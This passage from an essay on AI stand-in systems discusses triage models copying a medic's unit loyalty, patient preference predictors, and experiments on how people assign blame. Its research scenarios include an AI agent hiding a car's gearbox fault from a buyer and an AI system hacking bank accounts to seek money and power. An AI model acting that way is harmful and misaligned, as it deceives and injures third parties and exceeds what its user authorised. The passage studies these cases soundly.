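In the thief example from Ravichandran and colleagues, the system put the less injured person first because of that person's "moral merit". A hospital that adopted this setting would go against the AMA's guidance, even if the setting perfectly reproduced the views of the hospital's best surgeon.

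In the medic case, the stranger was worse hurt, so there was no tie to break. A defender might still make the much more modest proposal that loyalty should only break ties between equally urgent cases, and some tie-breaker is unavoidable when only one patient can go first. But the customary rule forbids all non-medical distinctions, so the safer reading is that a medic should break a tie by order of arrival or by lot.

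Under the Convention, only medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. So the experienced medic couldn't defend favouring the unit on the grounds that it makes its soldiers fight better, which may be true but is a military reason. The rule would still apply if every soldier had agreed in advance that medics could treat their own unit first, because the Convention doesn't allow the wounded to give up their rights under it.

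The treaty's rule has a justification that doesn't depend on anyone's particular loyalties, since any wounded soldier may end up at another unit's post. That is a reply to a sceptic who says a treaty is just one more moral opinion. The rule also leaves room for much of the disagreement that interests DARPA. Two medics can both go by medical reasons and still disagree about whether to treat the worst hurt first or the person most likely to survive. A system can reasonably follow a trusted medic on such questions. But an officer who approved a strong preference for one unit can't plead that no standard existed.

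### What a patient would choose and what a patient values

A patient's choice is more often a problem because it goes against what the patient cares about than because it breaks a rule. Earp and colleagues, like the philosopher Ben Schwan, want a predictor to identify the choice that fits a patient's deeper values, even if irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotion would lead the patient to choose differently.

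Suppose a patient with a phobia of needles has a dangerous infection that intravenous antibiotics would probably cure. She badly wants to see her grandchildren grow up, but she has refused every injection for years. While she could decide for herself, doctors generally had to accept her refusal. Now she is unconscious, and a perfectly accurate prediction would be that she would refuse again.

Schwan draws a distinction elsewhere that helps to explain why the doctors may treat her anyway. Respecting autonomy can mean caring about *authenticity*, whether a choice fits the person's own commitments, or *sovereignty*, whether the person controls what is theirs to control. When she refused while awake, she was exercising sovereignty, even though her refusals fitted her commitments badly. A forecast of her choice isn't a decision she has made, so authenticity counts for more, and it favours the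 antibiotics. She also won't feel the needle, so what she dreaded won't happen.

Earp and colleagues seem right about this case, but their answer gives a lot of power to whoever decides which wishes are deep. Most decisions about serious illness involve some fear. If fear were enough to disqualify a wish, a doctor who disagreed with the pneumonia patient could dismiss their dread of machines as a phobia. Sim and colleagues note that human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's preferences under stress or conflict, and appealing to the patient's deeper values gives them a respectable way to do so. White (2017), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, observes that bioethicists often consider authenticity too demanding a standard for practical use.

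It helps to ask how the patient regarded the fear. A patient who said "I know it's silly, I wish I could get over it" had disowned the fear, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If the patient instead calmly told their family several times that they would rather die than depend on a machine, the fear had become part of what they valued. Without evidence either way, the family should be slow to assume that the stated wish wasn't the real one.

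Predictions of a person's deeper values are also harder to test. The published tests compare a model's answers with what people say they would choose. For the woman who fears needles, a model would score higher by copying her phobia than by recommending antibiotics, so developers can't use an ordinary accuracy score to support a claim that their model predicts deeper values. Researchers could instead ask people which of their own choices they regret or would want a proxy to ignore, but people could change their minds about those answers too.

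In *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor*, Schwan (2022) accepts that such tools don't threaten autonomy in general but wants safeguards for the particular cases where they might. One sensible safeguard would be to show the family both the forecast and any sign that the patient disowned the reason for it. Anyone who then sets the forecast aside should be able to point to something the patient said or did.

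### Mistakes that fall on other people

The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that preventing harm to others is the only purpose that justifies using power over people against their will. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy? (2023)* describes this principle as almost axiomatic in bioethics. It suggests that a stand-in system would be allowed to reproduce a patient's bad judgment about their own life but not a medic's bad judgment about someone else's.

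There are several reasons to let people make their own mistakes. They bear most of the consequences, they usually know their own lives best, and most of us care about being in charge. The first two reasons still apply when a model predicts a patient's choice, but the last applies only weakly, since an unconscious patient isn't in charge. So a predicted mistake deserves less deference than one the patient actually makes. None of these reasons supports deferring to the experienced medic, because the stranger bears the consequences and gets no say, and the medic knows nothing about the stranger's life.

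Deference also makes more sense for values than for facts. Suppose the pneumonia patient would refuse a ventilator because they wrongly believe that nobody comes off one. The daughter should then ask what her parent would have wanted with the correct information. But if the patient would refuse because they value a few weeks at home more than a fair chance of another year, there is no error to correct, even if everyone at the bedside would choose differently.

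Patients' wishes can affect other people too. If two patients need the last ventilator, an accurate prediction that one of them would want it shows that the patient wouldn't have turned it down, but it doesn't give that patient a stronger claim.

### Who refuses when the agent is software

A human who acts for someone else may refuse a wrongful instruction, and sometimes must. An agent's legal duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders. If the car owner had asked a human assistant to hide the gearbox fault, the assistant could have refused, and the owner would have had to reconsider or tell the lie themselves.

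Software can decline only if somebody has designed or trained it to, and people building a system for fidelity may see no reason to do so. This is a problem even if fidelity is the only goal. The experienced medic has presumably refused things in the past, but a profile made of four attributes contains none of those refusals, so it copies the medic's leanings without the conscience that sometimes restrained them.

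The duty can't fall on the software, so whoever replaces a human with software should take it over. A swimming pool that replaces its lifeguard with a camera has to arrange for somebody to watch the screen. In the medic case, the junior medic can still refuse, provided the army has made that possible. In a fully automatic version, nobody at the post could refuse, so the army and the developer would have to decide in advance which rankings the system must never produce.

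*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial model for this. A language model lists the options and the relevant facts about each, then weights every fact. Constraints can rule out some options and reduce the weight of some facts. The system drops facts whose weights fall below a cutoff and picks the option with the highest remaining total. In the paper's example, a medic who has to be fair goes by the severity of the injuries and ignores social identity and age. A similar constraint could remove a casualty's unit from the calculation before anyone's loyalty affected the ranking.

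On 200 triage cases, the method raised the share of GPT-4o's choices that matched the requested attribute from 55% to 79%, though GPT-4o is now an old model. The test didn't measure whether the system ever does something forbidden, and human reviewers said the filtering of constraints needed improvement. Somebody also has to supply the constraint. If a commander can switch fairness off, the system is treating it as a preference rather than a reason to refuse. For a rule as simple as ignoring a casualty's unit, it would be safer to delete the unit and any clues to it, such as badges and names, before the model sees the case.

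A triage system also can't just refuse, because two people are bleeding. It needs a fallback, such as ranking the casualties by medical urgency and alerting a human.

### The medic case with two profiles

Suppose the system scores each casualty's medical urgency from 0 to 10 and adds 3 points for members of the experienced medic's unit, a bonus inferred from the medic's answers. The stranger scores 8 for urgency and the soldier scores 6.

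| Bonus for own unit | Stranger 8, soldier 6 | Stranger 6.5, soldier 6 | Both 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points (unedited) | Soldier first | Soldier first | Soldier first |
| 1 point (partly edited) | Stranger first | Soldier first | Soldier first |
| 0 points (fully edited) | Stranger first | Stranger first | Another rule must decide |

With the unedited profile, the soldier scores 9 points and the stranger 8, so the stranger dies. The army says it only copied a trusted expert. If someone looked at the 3-point bonus and left it in, that person has to justify the decision. If nobody looked, the army has to explain why it sent out the profile without checking it. The army can't claim it merely let something happen, because it installed the profile at the post.

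With the fully edited profile, the stranger goes first. Suppose the soldier dies waiting. His family learns that the medic, left to decide alone, would have saved him, and they ask who changed the number. The army can justify the change, because the stranger's need was greater and the law required it to go by need. But the army has to defend the decision as its own and can't call it the medic's judgment, because the medic disagreed.

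A partial edit doesn't avoid the problem. Cutting the bonus to 1 point saves this stranger but not one who scores only half a point above the soldier, so whoever sets the bonus decides which strangers lose. Even after the full edit, somebody has to decide how to settle ties. In a background report, the AMA (2022) similarly says of AI in general that developers have to express ideas such as fairness mathematically and specify an acceptable balance between competing aims.

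Many people seem to want an AI that copies their judgment but corrects its errors. Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about AI for self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Over a quarter thought it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter thought this very desirable. More than half rated correcting systematic errors or biases as essential or very desirable. The participants weren't medics, and unlike the junior medic, they were considering AI that worked for them.

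Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow reasoning that people endorse, not just patterns in their behaviour. They imagine a hiring manager who says that a range of educational backgrounds matters but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. The system could show the manager this conflict and let them choose whether to change the model or the decision. This would work well for the medic's hidden habit of going first to whichever casualty is talking. On seeing the habit, the medic would probably be horrified and ask the developers to remove it. The medic would then have helped make the correction, and the result would arguably be closer to the medic's values than the raw data were.

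If the medic has thought about loyalty to the unit for years and still believes in it, a calm and rested version of the medic would put the unit first too. Removing the bonus for the unit therefore overrules the medic's judgment rather than idealising it. The army should still remove the bonus, but it should stop calling the result the medic's profile, and it can't hold the medic answerable for rankings that depend on the change.

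Editing a profile can also make it worse. Another medic might treat wounded prisoners strictly in order of need, and a commander who saw this as a flaw might edit the medic's profile to give extra points to the commander's own side. The new profile would be less faithful to the medic and also unlawful. Claiming to have improved the profile would be no better a defence than claiming to have copied it accurately, because the commander would still have to show that treating prisoners later was permissible.

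## How people assign blame in experiments

In the medic case, the stranger's family will form their own view of who is to blame, and a jury might too, whatever the right answer is. Psychologists study such judgments by giving people short invented stories, changing one detail at a time, and asking how much each character is to blame. Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind about a digital twin, an agent that bargains for its owner, or a patient preference predictor, but a few experiments come close to testing how onlookers judge a faithful copy.

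### Credit and blame for a personalised model

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin uses a standard language model, a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing, or no AI. The post is either helpful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

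The table shows how many points the personalised model added compared with the standard one.

| Country | Participants | Change in credit | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | +14.3 (significant) | +1.8 |
| United States | 463 | +17.6 (significant) | −2.7 |
| Singapore | 288 | +17.6 (significant) | +3.7 |
| China | 603 | +5.1 | +5.3 (significant) |

Outside China, personalisation made a large difference to credit and little or none to blame. Robin got about as much credit for a helpful post from the personalised model as for one written without AI. (A programming error spoiled that comparison in Singapore.)

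Earp and colleagues say the asymmetry arises because credit and blame have different requirements. People earn credit through effort, skill and creativity, and a personalised model draws on work Robin once did. Blame for a harm like this requires only carelessness, and Robin was equally careless whichever model produced the post. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

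The Chinese results don't show this pattern, because credit and blame rose by almost the same amount. The rise in blame was also no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes towards it. British participants differed in another way, blaming Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of AI than for using none. Earp and colleagues didn't expect either result. They suggest that some people may suspect that a harmful post from a personalised model reflects faults in the user's own past work.

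A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Roughly pooling the results from the four countries gives about 2 extra points of blame for the personalised model, and the true figure is unlikely to be much above 5. Even 5 points would be far less than the effect on credit in three of the countries. But blame was higher than credit in every condition, so it may have had less room to rise. The researchers also excluded nearly 30% of the British and American participants, mostly for failing a question about how language models work, so the results may not hold for people who understand the technology less well.

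A bigger limitation for stand-in systems is that Robin chose to use the model and published the post carelessly in every version. Participants also never learned whether Robin's earlier writing contained disinformation. The model may have copied Robin's style while producing falsehoods that Robin would never have written. In the seller case, by contrast, the agent copies the habit that hurts the buyer. The experiment shows that personalisation adds little to the blame for someone who is already clearly careless, which fits the delegation view. It doesn't test whether people would blame someone merely for being copied.

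In a follow-up, *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 774 people in the UK. Participants saw identical paintings and read that the artist had made them by hand, with a standard image generator, or with one personalised to the artist. Personalisation again raised the credit people gave the artist, and made them more willing to call the artist the author. They didn't find the paintings more beautiful, and were no more willing to call them "true art". The effect on credit therefore isn't limited to writing, but the scenarios involved no harm, so the studies provide no evidence about blame.

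### A death after triage

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two experiments that are closer to the medic case. In the scenario, an AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

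In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to approve each decision ("in the loop"), could step in when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop"). The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The first is that the system reliably tracks the reasons that the relevant humans would find morally decisive. The second is that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects.

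| Party rated | Difference when the nurse had no control | Difference when the system failed both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Practically none | None detected |
| Nurse | Very large (more than 1.39 standard deviations) | None detected |
| IT staff | Medium to large (more than 0.73) | About 2% of the variation in ratings |
| Hospital board | Medium to large (more than 0.73) | About 3% of the variation in ratings |

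The middle column seems to show that participants shifted responsibility from the nurse to the people behind the system. They were about as lenient towards a nurse who could only step in as towards one who had to approve decisions. This matters for the junior medic, because an army might expect the public to be more lenient towards someone who supervises a ranking than towards someone who approves it.

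The two conditions accounted for 2% or 3% of the variation in how responsible participants held the IT staff and the board, which is rather small for an effect the abstract calls "pronounced". More interestingly, participants held those two parties more responsible for a badly designed system without holding the nurse less responsible, so they didn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out.

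Of the conditions in these experiments, the tracking condition is the closest to fidelity, since a faithful copy of a medic tracks that medic's reasons. But the system always met both conditions or neither, so the results can't show whether participants cared about the reasons it followed or about having somebody who understood it. The story also has no experienced medic whom participants could blame.

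*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. Simple explanations of an AI system's decision didn't change whom participants blamed, but openly discriminatory explanations led them to blame the developers and users more. If the triage system displayed "member of our unit" as its reason for treating the soldier first, people would probably blame the army more.

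### Leaving the means to the machine

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the seller case. About 160 people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to get money. The versions varied in how much of this the user had asked for, and participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

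| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| To make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the request didn't say how to get the money. A user who only asked for money got no more blame than one whose AI system decided for itself to seek money and power. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal, and these ratings suggest that onlookers might blame them less for it. But the user here had no obvious reason to expect a bank robbery, and onlookers might be less forgiving of a car owner who could foresee what the agent would do.

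Research on self-driving cars suggests that people blame someone more if that person deliberately shaped the machine's choices. McManus and Rutchick, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, found that people blamed a car's owner less for a deadly crash when the car was in full control, unless the owner had programmed it. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports that people blamed users less, and manufacturers and technology executives more, when the users didn't know about the programming that led to the harm. If this pattern carried over, people would excuse the experienced medic for not knowing that the army was using their answers. But the comparison is loose, because the car owners were using the machine and the medic isn't.

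### Blaming the software

Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI a lot of blame, although few philosophers think today's systems can deserve any. This becomes a practical problem when a court has to find somebody who can pay compensation.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

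When jurors could no longer blame the AI, some of its share often went to the user or the victim rather than the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where the AI had received blame, depending on the calculation. The range is so wide partly because the shares had to add up to 100%, so removing the AI raised someone else's share even if the juror hadn't changed their mind about anyone. Still, the shift is a concern for the buyer in the seller case, because a juror who first blames the agent may end up asking why the buyer didn't have the car inspected.

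How researchers measure blame can also change the results. PLOS's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes experiments by Minjoo Joo in which people blamed an AI system more if they thought its mind was more like a human's. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed total of blame, but not when they rated each party separately. A stand-in system that writes in its owner's voice may seem especially human, so a company might benefit if jurors have to assign each party a percentage of the blame.

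### What the ratings can show

Ratings like these help predict whom the public will blame, which an army or hospital needs to know before it uses a stand-in system. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that people may be less willing to follow rules for assigning responsibility that conflict too sharply with ordinary intuitions, because such rules can seem arbitrary. The ratings can also expose confusions, so that if jurors tend to transfer the machine's blame to the victim, a judge can warn them about it.

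But we can't determine who deserves blame from the ratings. Whether the triage nurse is at fault depends on what the nurse could have noticed and done, even if 90% of participants think otherwise. Many participants who blame an AI system are probably wrong.

The ratings deserve some weight, because philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases. The example of the sister who refuses a loan in your name works only if readers agree that the refusal wasn't yours. If most people who thought about it carefully disagreed, the example would be weaker evidence. Survey answers deserve more weight when they depend on something that could plausibly matter, such as whether a user knew about the programming, than when they depend on whether the researchers asked for percentages.

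Most of these studies also use a single question about blame or responsibility, and the answer can combine several judgments. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) covers eight kinds of responsibility for bail decisions, including whether the decision-maker should justify the decision, take the blame or compensate people. Participants blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree and wanted both to justify their decisions, but were much more inclined to give humans the task of protecting defendants' rights.

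### An experiment that separates likeness from authorisation

To test the main views about stand-in systems, researchers would have to vary likeness and authorisation separately. They could use a version of the seller case in which Alex, who owns a car with a failing gearbox, is travelling and out of reach. Alex's brother sets up an AI agent to sell the car, and the agent's listing doesn't mention the fault. The brother knows about the gearbox but only glances at the listing before posting it. The buyer's money reaches Alex's account before Alex hears about the sale.

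Half the participants would read that Alex had asked the brother to set up the agent, and half that the brother did it without asking. Each half would then split into three groups:

- **Faithful copy:** Alex usually hides faults when selling things, and the agent learned to do this from Alex's emails.
- **Coincidence:** Alex usually hides faults, but the agent is a standard one that never saw Alex's emails and hides faults anyway.
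- **Poor copy:** Alex always mentions faults, and the agent hides this one despite learning from Alex's emails.

The experiment includes the coincidence group because people may blame Alex simply for being dishonest. Alex has the same character in this group as in the faithful-copy group, and the only difference is whether the agent copied it.

Participants would rate Alex, the brother and the company behind the agent on separate scales. If they judged in line with one of the four main views, the results should look like this:

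| View | Expected ratings |
|---|---|
| Whoever delegates is responsible | High blame for Alex in all three authorised versions and low blame in the others |
| The person copied is responsible | High blame for Alex whenever the agent is a faithful copy, authorised or not |
| The humans who act on the output stay responsible | High blame for the brother in all six versions |
| Makers and institutions are responsible | High blame for the company in all six versions, since it could have made the agent ask about the gearbox |

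The most informative comparison is between the faithful copy and the coincidence in the versions where the brother acted without asking. Alex did nothing in either, so if people blamed Alex more for the faithful copy, they would be treating being copied as a reason for blame. The same difference in the authorised versions would be harder to interpret, because an owner can more easily foresee what a faithful copy will do. Earp and colleagues' experiment resembles only the authorised versions.

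Participants should also say whether the concealment reflects Alex's character, whether Alex owes the buyer an explanation, and whether Alex should pay for the gearbox. When the copy is faithful but unauthorised, people might well say that the concealment reflects Alex's character and still not blame Alex for the sale.

If the ratings vary about as much as those of Earp and colleagues' British participants, the researchers would need roughly 170 people per version, or a little over 1,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions. To look for a responsibility gap, they would need another version in which Alex, the brother and the company had all been careful. They would then ask participants whether anyone deserves blame, and whether it bothers them if nobody does.

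If people did blame Alex more for the unauthorised copy, anyone with years of emails online would have a practical reason to worry about who might copy them, though the finding wouldn't show that Alex deserved the extra blame.
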